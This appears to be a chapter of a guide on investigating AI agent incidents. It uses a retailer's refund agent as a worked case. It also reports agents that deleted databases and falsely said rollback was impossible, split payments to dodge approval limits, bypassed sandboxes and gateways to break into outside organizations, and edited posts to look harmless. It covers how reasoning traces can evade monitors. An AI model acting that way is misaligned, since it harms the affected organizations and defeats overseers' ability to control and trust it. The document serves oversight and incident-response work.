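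Aegis, the program that checks tool calls before they run, is slower because it does more. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) reports a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive tool calls. Nian and colleagues add that 95% of the calls took less than 14.7 milliseconds and 99% less than 23.1. The timing covers reading the call's contents, sending them to the checking program and back, looking for signs of risk and applying the rules. At the median delay, checking the retailer's 20,000 monthly refunds would take less than three minutes in total.

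The 48 attacks that Aegis blocked fell into seven categories, including hidden instructions, unauthorized tool use and data theft. Aegis raised false alarms on six of the 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. Because six is a small count, the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Neither test measured whether the signed log resists tampering.

### Actions that never reached the log

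A hash chain can prove that nobody changed the records it contains, but not that it contains every action. Suppose the refund agent can also use a web browser, logs in to the card processor's website and issues a sixth refund, for $96. The payment software never receives that request, so it writes no entry. The chain and signatures are still valid and the auditor's copy still matches, but the sixth refund is missing from the trail.

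Kodathala saw something similar when testing the gateway with two agent programs. When an agent's built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web were left on, the model used them to carry out the sensitive action without contacting the gateway. The retailer should therefore remove every other route to the action. It can turn off the browser, withhold the card processor's password, and block network connections that bypass the gateway.

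It will still be hard to know whether every route around the gateway is closed. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It suggests that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that an approved version of the gateway was running, but that would not reveal a second route.

### Checking the trail against the ledger and the mail server

The retailer can look for missing entries by comparing its trail with the card processor's statement and the mail server's records. Its internal copy of the payments would be weaker evidence, because the engineer who can edit the trail might be able to edit the copy too.

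The comparison is easiest if the agent has its own account and the payment software gives each refund a reference number that appears in both records. Suppose the April trail lists 19,998 paid refunds, and the processor's statement lists 20,001 from refund-agent's account:

| Where the refund appears | Number | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 19,996 | Whether the amount and card agree |
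| Only the processor's statement | 5 | Whether the date explains it, or someone bypassed the log |
| Only the trail | 2 | Whether the payment failed or went through later |

Three of the five extra refunds on the statement were requested late on March 31, and the processor dated them April 1. The two refunds that appear only in the trail were requested in the last minutes of April and are on the May statement. The other two extra refunds have no entry in the trail for any month. Either the agent issued them by another route or someone else used its account, and the processor's record of where the requests came from may show which.

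Comparing totals would have hidden most of this, because the totals differ by only three. If the trail had also included two refunds that failed without anyone noticing, the difference would have shrunk to one. The retailer therefore has to match individual payments.

Email records are harder to interpret. The mail server logs each message's sender, recipient, time and identifier. The retailer can search this log for messages from the agent's address that have no matching tool call. One call can produce several messages if it has several recipients, and the server may retry a failed delivery. A message the server accepted may not have reached the customer.

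The retailer should also compare the contents. If the trail holds a fingerprint of the text the agent submitted, an investigator can calculate the fingerprint of the archived message and check whether the two match. The investigator should use only the body of the message, because mail servers add lines at the top. A match would establish that the agent wrote the statement about an approval, but the investigator would need the approval log to show that the statement was false.

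This method finds only actions in systems that the retailer thinks to check. If the agent opened an account with a new delivery company and booked a courier, the booking might not appear in the card processor's list of refunds or on the mail server, but a monthly review of supplier invoices might reveal it.

### Personal data in a permanent log

A detailed audit trail can contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. A customer might explain a return by mentioning a pregnancy or a death in the family, and an agent that reads the message will log it unless someone prevents that. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, with exceptions such as data a company needs for a legal claim. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with such rules but do not solve the problem.

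Deletion also conflicts with the hash chain. If the retailer removes a customer's message from the middle of the chain, the checker will report a break, just as it would after tampering.

One way around this is to keep the message outside the chain and put only its fingerprint in the record. The retailer can later delete the message, and the chain stays valid because the fingerprint has not changed. In Kodathala's version, the gateway encrypts the contents and can erase them while leaving the row in place.

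A plain fingerprint may still reveal short pieces of data. Someone who has the fingerprint of an email address can calculate the fingerprints of likely addresses until one matches. The retailer can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each address before it calculates the fingerprint, then destroying that value when it deletes the address.

Another method is to encrypt each event with its own key and destroy that key when the data has to be erased. *Agent Flight Recorder* warns that destroying only the event's key may not be enough. In its design, the program derives each event's key from a key for the whole batch, so anyone with the batch key can calculate the deleted key again. The paper does not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. It says compliance depends partly on whether the remaining data still points to a person. If the retailer keeps order number 58213 in the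 record, that number still points to the customer as long as the order system has their name.

Suppose the customer in the refund case asks the retailer in September to delete everything it holds about him. If the retailer deletes chat message 7741, it can still show that five payments went out, but not whether he asked to be paid in parts. It would have a good argument for keeping the message while it is trying to recover the $380, but a much weaker one if nobody is disputing the refund. Either way, the retailer should log who deleted what and why, so that a deletion request can't be used to get rid of inconvenient evidence.

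The retailer may also have to show logs to people who shouldn't see everything. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that investigators get fuller versions if they need them. The retailer should redact a copy rather than the original, because removing text changes the fingerprint. If each event has its own key, the retailer could also give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand without revealing the others.

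### How long to keep the logs

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete activity logs for an initial period and extend that period if an investigation is needed. They also suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. Where a statute sets a minimum retention period, the initial period can't be shorter.

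For example, the retailer could keep the full chat and inputs for six months, and a short entry about each payment for as long as it keeps its accounts. If a customer disputed a refund, the retailer would suspend deletion for that order alone and still delete most customers' messages on schedule.

The proposal works only if someone notices the problem before the initial period ends. If the retailer kept full logs for 30 days and the customer complained on day 45, the logs would already have been deleted. The retailer can look at how long past complaints took to arrive and set the period to cover nearly all of them.

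The model provider may keep records for a much shorter time. According to Ezell and colleagues, under its 2025 terms Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store the data by default unless the law requires it.

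A hospital group might want a contract that bars the provider from keeping what the model receives and writes, so that applicants' or patients' details do not stay with another company. The group would then have to keep its own copy, because it could not get one from the provider after an incident. If neither keeps a copy, investigators may be unable to find the cause. Ezell and colleagues suggest strict limits on who can get these contracts, mainly to reduce misuse. Reducing misuse would be a poor reason to refuse a hospital, which may have a stronger case for privacy than most customers.

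### When logs are missing

If the retailer loses its audit trail, other systems may still hold some of the records. The payment processor has the payments, the mail server has the email, and the customer may have saved the chat. None of these would show what the payment software checked before it allowed each refund.

If a record doesn't show which agent wrote a passage, a statistical pattern hidden in the text can help identify the agent. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) create this pattern by giving each agent a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of next word. An auditor with all the keys can then test which agent's pattern best fits each passage.

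The researchers measured how much of a text the method assigned to the right agent. In a separate test, they used records of failed tasks to measure how often three existing methods identified the agent responsible for the failure.

| Test | Without the hidden pattern | With the hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Text assigned to the right agent, four to six agents | 73–77%, from wording alone | 82–87% |
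| Agent responsible for a failure, names present | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Agent responsible for a failure, names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |

The low figures in the last row measure a harder task, so they do not show a fall from 82–87%. Finding the agent at fault was difficult even with the names present. Once the names were gone, the pattern made a real difference, but it still pointed to the wrong agent more than three-quarters of the time. That might help an investigator decide where to look first, but it would not justify blaming a particular agent, let alone its owner.

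The method has to be in place before the text is written, and every agent has to use it honestly. Heavy rewriting weakens the pattern, and the researchers did not test attempts to remove or forge it. The method also can't recover an approval that nobody recorded.

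## Explaining why the agent acted

A complete, unaltered log can prove that the refund agent paid $480 in five parts without approval, but it doesn't show why the agent split the payment. The retailer needs some idea of the reason before it can fix the problem.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Suppose the refund agent wrote in its trace, just before the first payment, that the customer was "owed $480 under the limit". The trace is good evidence of what the model wrote at the time. That text may have influenced the model's next step, because the model continued from it, but other influences may not appear in the trace.

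The retailer can also ask the agent afterwards why it acted. The answer comes from a new run of the model on whatever text remains in the conversation. If the software has dropped the trace by then, the model can only produce an explanation that fits the events still recorded there. Its answer may contain useful leads, such as the name of a file for staff to check, but it isn't a recollection of why the agent acted.

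The third option is to rerun the case many times with one thing changed, such as the wording of the refund policy. If the agent splits the refund much less often after the change, the wording made a difference. This tests a cause directly, but it only shows how often the agent splits the refund, so it can't prove what caused the split on the afternoon of April 14.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building, although he had ordered a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had then told him a rollback to an earlier version was "impossible in this case," but that "the rollback did work." The Stack quotes what appears to be Replit's documentation, where Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim.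 It lists database changes among the things a rollback covers.

Tom's Hardware reports that the agent also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100. No log could confirm that it panicked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and, according to Fortune (2025), announced automatic separation of development and live databases. His fix suggests a more useful explanation than panic, that an agent doing development work could reach live data.

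The PocketOS deletion has fewer witnesses. In his post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the Cursor coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in one API call to the hosting company Railway. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* warns that some of the details come from the chatbot. That article and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* both rely on Crane's post, so neither independently confirms the deletion.

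| Statement | Who made it | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deleted live data | Agent and Lemkin | Masad confirmed it |
| A rollback was impossible | Agent | False, since Lemkin recovered the data |
| The agent "panicked" | Agent | None |
| PocketOS lost its database and backups in one nine-second call | Crane | Founder's word alone; Railway's logs could confirm it |
| The agent was fixing a credential mismatch and used a token it had found | Crane, perhaps partly from the agent | Founder's word alone; the agent's call log could confirm it |
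| The agent broke its safety rules | Agent, quoted by Crane | Founder's word that it wrote this; the rules need checking against its instructions |
| PocketOS got its data back | The Verge | The restored database could confirm it |

Like the OpenClaw agent's apology to Yue, the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, even if Crane quoted it exactly. The agent could have listed the same broken rules whether it had ignored them, misread them or lost them from its context.

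### How well traces reflect what drives the output

Researchers have doubted traces since at least 2023, when Turpin and colleagues showed that models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. Other researchers that year cut traces short or inserted mistakes in them to see whether the answer changed. These results concern older models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a later comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though that comparison tested only one type of hint.

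Even so, newer models' reasoning traces can omit what influenced their answers. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). An unmentioned hint doesn't always make a trace false, because the hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Exame reports that Zaman and Srivastava applied other measures to traces that had failed the hint test and, for some models, found more than half of those traces faithful.

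Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested models' reasoning traces and their later explanations in the same experiment. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, on which Einstein nearly always appears. They inserted a sentence in the trace telling the model to leave him out, giving either a hostile reason ("I hate human") or a plausible one (that propagandists had misused his name), and then asked the model why he was missing. They ran 50 such questions 100 times each per model and condition, for a total of 45,000 runs.

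| Model | Item listed, nothing planted | Item listed, hostile reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Admitted hostile reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the answers, so a trace can influence what a model answers. The later explanations were much less reliable. Models usually gave an unrelated reason, such as wanting a range of fields.

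The admission rates may be somewhat too low because Hao and colleagues report asking the question in all 30,000 altered runs, including those where the model had listed the item anyway. If none of those counted as admissions, DeepSeek-R1 admitted the plausible reason in about 63% of the runs where that reason worked, but the hostile one in only 7%. The experiment also used lists instead of agents with tools, and planted sentences instead of ones the models wrote themselves.

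A reasoning trace can also misrepresent when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when an answer settled inside nine fairly small models with when it appeared in the trace. The two often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept writing reasoning after its answer had settled. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model can't do the task without the reasoning. Splitting $480 into five parts takes very little reasoning, so the refund agent's trace deserves less trust than the trace of a long calculation would.

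### Traces that are harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. By September, the company had a model with much more control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect what the model is doing. When OpenAI told the models to alter their reasoning in a particular way, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and Sol in 16.1%, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

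A retailer would not normally tell its agent to disguise its reasoning, so the tests without such instructions are more relevant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in these tests to shorter traces, some of them empty. In two sets of tests, the gap remained even for long traces. A change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in the trace looked independent of the change.

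OpenAI says that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety and security restrictions than Sol overall. A company could therefore upgrade to an agent that breaks fewer restrictions and find its rare failures harder to explain.

Astra may not be an exception. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, although the paper relies on two imperfect proxies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. Its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

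Reading a trace can make a reviewer miss more violations. Exame describes an AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model checked records of Astra's violations. It missed 19% when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI didn't publish the number of records or explain the difference. In OpenAI's own tests, monitors that could read traces did substantially better than those that saw only actions, so the retailer shouldn't discard its traces. It could ask its reviewer to reach a first judgment from the log before opening the trace.

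### When the three accounts disagree

Anthropic used all three kinds of evidence to investigate incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its trace that it was in a simulation, and in July 2026 Anthropic gave this belief as the apparent reason for the attacks. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said it believed.

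The investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers to follow-up questions were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told no outside observer would see its answers. The model's stated belief therefore explained much less of its behavior than the trace suggested.

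Reruns gave a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

### Rerunning the refund case

The phrase "owed $480 under the limit" is consistent with at least five causes:

- Prompt 14 says "You may refund up to $100 without approval", and the agent applied this to each payment.
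- The agent had the rule per order in its instructions and split the refund to avoid asking for approval.
- It had read a document that gives shift leads a limit of $500, and it split the refund only because the payment tool accepts no more than $100 at a time.
- The customer insisted that he was owed $480, and the agent repeated this and looked for a way to pay.
- The phrase had no effect, and the agent would have split the refund whatever it wrote.

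The flaw in the payment software explains only why the money could be paid out. Engineers can confirm the flaw without the agent by sending two $96 requests for one test order and checking whether both go through.

To test the policy text, the retailer can rerun the case in a copy of the system where no money moves. It keeps the same model, customer message and order details, and changes only the sentence about the limit, the payment check, or both. The new sentence reads "You may refund up to $100 in total per order without approval, counting earlier refunds." The tool's description stays the same, so the agent can't tell which check is running until it requests a second payment. A hundred runs of each combination might give these invented results:

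| Policy text | Payment check | Runs that requested more than $100 without approval | Runs that paid more than $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Per payment | 62 | 62 |
| Clear | Per payment | 9 | 9 |
| Original | Per order | 58 | 0 |
| Clear | Per order | 8 | 0 |

With these results, the ambiguous text explains most of the splitting, and the payment check explains why the splitting cost money. The difference between 62 and 58 must be chance, because the agent saw the same information in both sets of runs up to its second request. If the figure had stayed near 60 with the clear text, the retailer would next have to vary the customer's message or the tool's description.

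The retailer can test the trace in a similar way. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) suggests changing a step that should matter and checking whether the output changes as expected. Staff could replace "under the limit" with "over the limit for one order" and let the agent continue. If it then asks for approval, the wording of the trace can affect what it does. The original phrase may still have been a by-product of some earlier influence.

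The reruns should include a change that ought to make no difference, such as a different customer name. When UK AISI varied features of its test scenarios, about half of the changes in behavior came from what it calls non-strategic factors. These include incidental details, such as the scenario's date, and explicit instructions to behave well.

### What can prevent a good test

A model can give different outputs to the same input, so one rerun proves little. If the agent splits a refund in one run out of 200, a batch of 100 runs has about a 61% chance of containing no split. The original event may also have been unusual. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but in most reruns it continued.

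The model provider may have retired model 2.1 before the customer complains. Tests on its replacement would show how the new model behaves, which would help prevent another loss, but they would provide little evidence about the old one. The retailer should therefore run its tests soon after it discovers the refunds.

Tools change too. The live order page now shows five refunds, so the test has to replay the page as it looked on April 14. Saved results work only while the agent repeats its original steps. If it looks up something new, staff have to invent a result, and the model may notice. Exame reports an OpenAI study in which six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled episodes from real coding work. A refund agent that suspects a test might follow the rules more carefully than it did with a real customer.

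The trace may be unavailable. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because their developers don't publish full traces. Even specialist evaluators can face limits on seeing or using traces. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, had no access to the traces of GPT-5.6 Sol. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's models, which AISI said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident data also omits traces. If a company lacks the original trace but kept the inputs, it can still rerun the agent with different policy text and count what it does.

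### What the retailer can truthfully tell people

The retailer can use its records to explain to the customer what happened, without a theory about the model. It can tell him that its automated agent sent five payments totaling $480, that company rules required a person's approval above $100 per order, and that nobody gave that approval. It should also tell him that the email about an approval was wrong.

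If a regulator asks for the cause and the retailer has done the reruns, the retailer could write: "With the original policy text, the agent tried to exceed the limit in 62 of 100 reruns. With a clearer text, it did so in 9. Our payment software checked each payment separately, so it let the excess through." The retailer should name the model version it tested and say which parts of the system it had to simulate. It can include the trace as something the agent wrote, without presenting it as the agent's motive.

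If the model had been retired before anyone could test it, the retailer could still report the fault in the payment check. But the retailer would have to write that it does not know why the agent split the refund, even if the agent had since written a fluent apology.

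## Detecting an unapproved action, containing it and telling those affected

Finding out why the refund agent split a payment could take weeks, during which the agent would keep issuing about 670 refunds a day. The retailer therefore has to limit the damage before it knows the cause.

Suppose a shift lead opens order 58213 on the afternoon of April 14, because the customer has asked when his money will arrive, and sees five refunds instead of one. The work from there would usually go in this order:

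1. Notice: she reports the order to the engineer on call.
2. Judge severity: the engineer searches for other orders with several refunds and finds eleven from the past week.
3. Stop the agent: he turns off its refund tool, and staff take over refunds.
4. Revoke credentials: he disables the refund-agent account and cancels its tokens, in case another copy of the agent is still running.
5. Preserve evidence: he copies the conversations, prompt, settings and logs, and suspends scheduled deletion for those orders.
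6. Reverse what he can: the payments team cancels any refund that the card processor has not yet sent.
7. Notify: the operations manager corrects the false email and tells anyone else affected.

Revoking an agent's credentials sometimes has to come before stopping it, because revocation works even if the agent ignores instructions. Yue typed three orders to stop, but the OpenClaw agent kept deleting her email. If she had been able to revoke its mailbox access from her phone, she could have stopped the deletions anyway.

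### Judging severity

The money lost so far is a poor guide to severity, especially in the first hour. It's more useful to ask whether the agent is still acting, whether anyone can undo the effects, whether people outside the company are affected, and whether the agent got around a control. The retailer could settle the answers in advance:

| Event | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| One refund $4 over the limit | Check the rule the next working day | Payments team |
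| Split refunds on twelve orders | Turn off the refund tool within the hour | Any shift lead, or the engineer on call |
| The agent logs in with a shift lead's password | Stop every copy and revoke every credential at once | The first person to see it |

The last event is the most serious, even if no money has moved, because once an agent uses a login nobody gave it, the limits on its own account no longer restrict the damage it can do.

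OpenAI described plans for a similar scheme in its August 2026 technical report. Behaviors that would trigger escalation include trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and bypassing another company's security. These triggers depend on what the agent did rather than on how much harm has followed.

### When one step gets in the way of another

Shutting down an agent can destroy evidence. The agent may hold temporary files and parts of the conversation in memory, and these disappear when it stops. The engineer can often avoid this by cutting off the agent's tools and network first, then pausing the machine and copying it before the shutdown. That takes a few minutes, which is fine for a refund agent that can no longer pay anyone. If an agent is deleting a database and the engineer can't cut off its access, they should shut the agent down and accept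 the loss of evidence.

A sudden stop can also leave a payment half finished, so the engineer should check the log for requests with no result. When he revokes access, he should disable the account instead of deleting it, since deletion may remove its history.

Repairs can also erase evidence. In early July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt a server on which its agents had been leaving messages for one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. Responders had preserved the old server's storage beforehand, so they did not lose the evidence permanently.

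On July 20, OpenAI's responders found credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, among files saved from an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after an attack on its own systems. The match helped both companies realize that they were probably investigating the same event. If OpenAI had deleted the files during cleanup, it might have taken longer to learn whom to tell.

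An agent may also tamper with evidence outside the company. The UK's AISI found that one agent edited its earlier public posts to look harmless after someone challenged its proposed change to an open-source project. In a comparison of incidents republished by Mondaq, lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler therefore advise companies to ask whether agents need write access to systems that might later become part of an investigation. They also suggest picking one important agent workflow and checking which of its records would still exist after 90 days.

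Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It doesn't have to wait for their permission, so it can make an urgent fix soon after informing them.

Outside investigators may need a company's correspondence as well as its agents' logs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. A company that saves only the logs could lose the emails in which people decided to let a test continue.

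### OpenAI and Hugging Face

By May 2026, OpenAI's agents had begun misusing the server that supplied software packages to their research environment. The environment was supposed to control their internet access. On May 12, one agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file, and other agents soon added notes. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and found instances of forbidden internet access.

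On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a test of the models' hacking skills, in which agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The agents had already gained administrator access to the server the day before, and they kept using it for another week. The staff's advice may have seemed reasonable because the agents' task was to break into software and the alert concerned only OpenAI's own network.

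The next alert came because the agents' heavy use made the server unavailable late on July 4. On July 5, responders found the unauthorized administrator access, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the weaknesses they knew about and resumed the hacking tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt server and had started a new message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

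The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On July 19, another alert about its own systems led OpenAI to investigate. On July 20, it linked its agents to the attack and informed Hugging Face. It stopped the active tests and told the public on July 21. It later paused some training and had the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' behavior.

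The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, however, its own alert came first and the conversation with Hugging Face confirmed the link. Dated records of the alert and the messages could settle which came first. Under either account, the June 27 decision came two weeks before the attack.

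### Anthropic, AISI and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. Staff stopped all hacking tests that day, and by July 24 they had found three intrusions into real organizations, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the organizations on July 27 and the public on July 30. It managed to reach two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

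The search took two days, but Anthropic had held some of the evidence for about three months. It could find the April runs only because it still had their transcripts. If a rule had deleted them after 30 days, only the victims could have told Anthropic about the runs, and the two it reached didn't know about them.

AISI was the fastest to respond once it had an alert. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of July 28, 2026. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

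That hour covers only containment. The unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, and AISI caught it through general network monitoring because the test itself had no monitoring. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken action against real people or organizations. The worst attempt failed without AISI's help because a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project had refused to accept malicious code from an agent.

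The Australian case took much longer. On June 18 (early on June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance program Medicare. The portal held aggregated data, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

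Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by August 12, during a review of old runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10 at an address meant for tips from the public. Agency staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

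According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short message in August with the date and the name of the portal would have let Services Australia check its own logs a month earlier. Phoning the agency's security team would also have avoided the delay while the message sat in an inbox.

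The government's systems had problems too. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had blocked the agent, which then "found a way around those blocks". He added that investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the access. A blocked request can be a useful warning only if the system reports it to someone.

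| Case | Unapproved activity | Detection | Notice to those affected | First activity to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19, linked to the attack on July 20 | July 20 | 9 days |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 27 | 12 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| AISI, GitHub and its users | July 25–28 | July 28 | GitHub before publication on August 4 | At most 10 days |
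| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | 84 days |

The first row depends heavily on when the count starts. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to tell anyone outside the company if the count starts around May 26, when staff saw the forbidden internet access. The table also doesn't show which organization was most competent, because AISI was examining three days of activity in one test, while the two companies were searching months of old runs.

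### Having a log, an alert and someone who must act

Anthropic had a log of the April intrusions but no alert, so nobody read the transcripts until another company's announcement gave staff a reason to search them. OpenAI staff investigated an alert on June 27 but decided to let the run continue. AISI had an alert and staff who could stop everything within the hour.

OpenAI's gap on June 27 is the hardest to close with software. The alert that day came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and didn't prevent it. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the calculation after it knew what to look for.

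A written incident response plan wasn't enough either. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes one that already covered triage, investigation and reports to outsiders, but the on-call staff seem to have lacked a rule for what to do when they were unsure. OpenAI has since added such a rule for the most severe alerts. On-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

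Under the new rule, a responder needs a reason to let a run continue, whereas before they needed a reason to stop one that other people wanted to finish. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, and if these become common, staff may start to dismiss alerts quickly to avoid them. OpenAI would have to track how often they do.

The retailer could adopt a version of this rule for its refund agent. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, so the two steps together could take an hour. The retailer can afford the 28 or so refunds the agent issues in that time. But an hour is too slow for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds, so the retailer would need software that blocks the action.

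The person responsible for reporting a problem must also have the authority to stop it. If the shift lead must report a strange refund but only the head of payments can turn off the tool, the agent will keep issuing refunds all weekend. Even if she can turn it off, she may wait until Monday if her manager complains about every interruption. The retailer should name a backup for each shift and state in writing that nobody will be penalized for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

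### Reports of many more incidents

The four cases are a small and unusual sample. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, according to Marcus's (2026) account of the same report in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*.

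By the same date, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review covers roughly 50 petabytes of data and could take months. OpenAI said Hugging Face was still the most severe case it had found.

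On November 16, California alleged in its lawsuit that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents, so nobody outside the company can yet check what counts as an incident.

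The three figures measure different things, so they can't be added together. An "incident" under investigation could be a single odd request, one loss of control could affect several organizations, and a notified organization may have suffered no damage. Calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many runs the companies searched.

Outsiders have found some incidents. In September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. They rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. Later that month, OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* quotes the company's promise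 to favor transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

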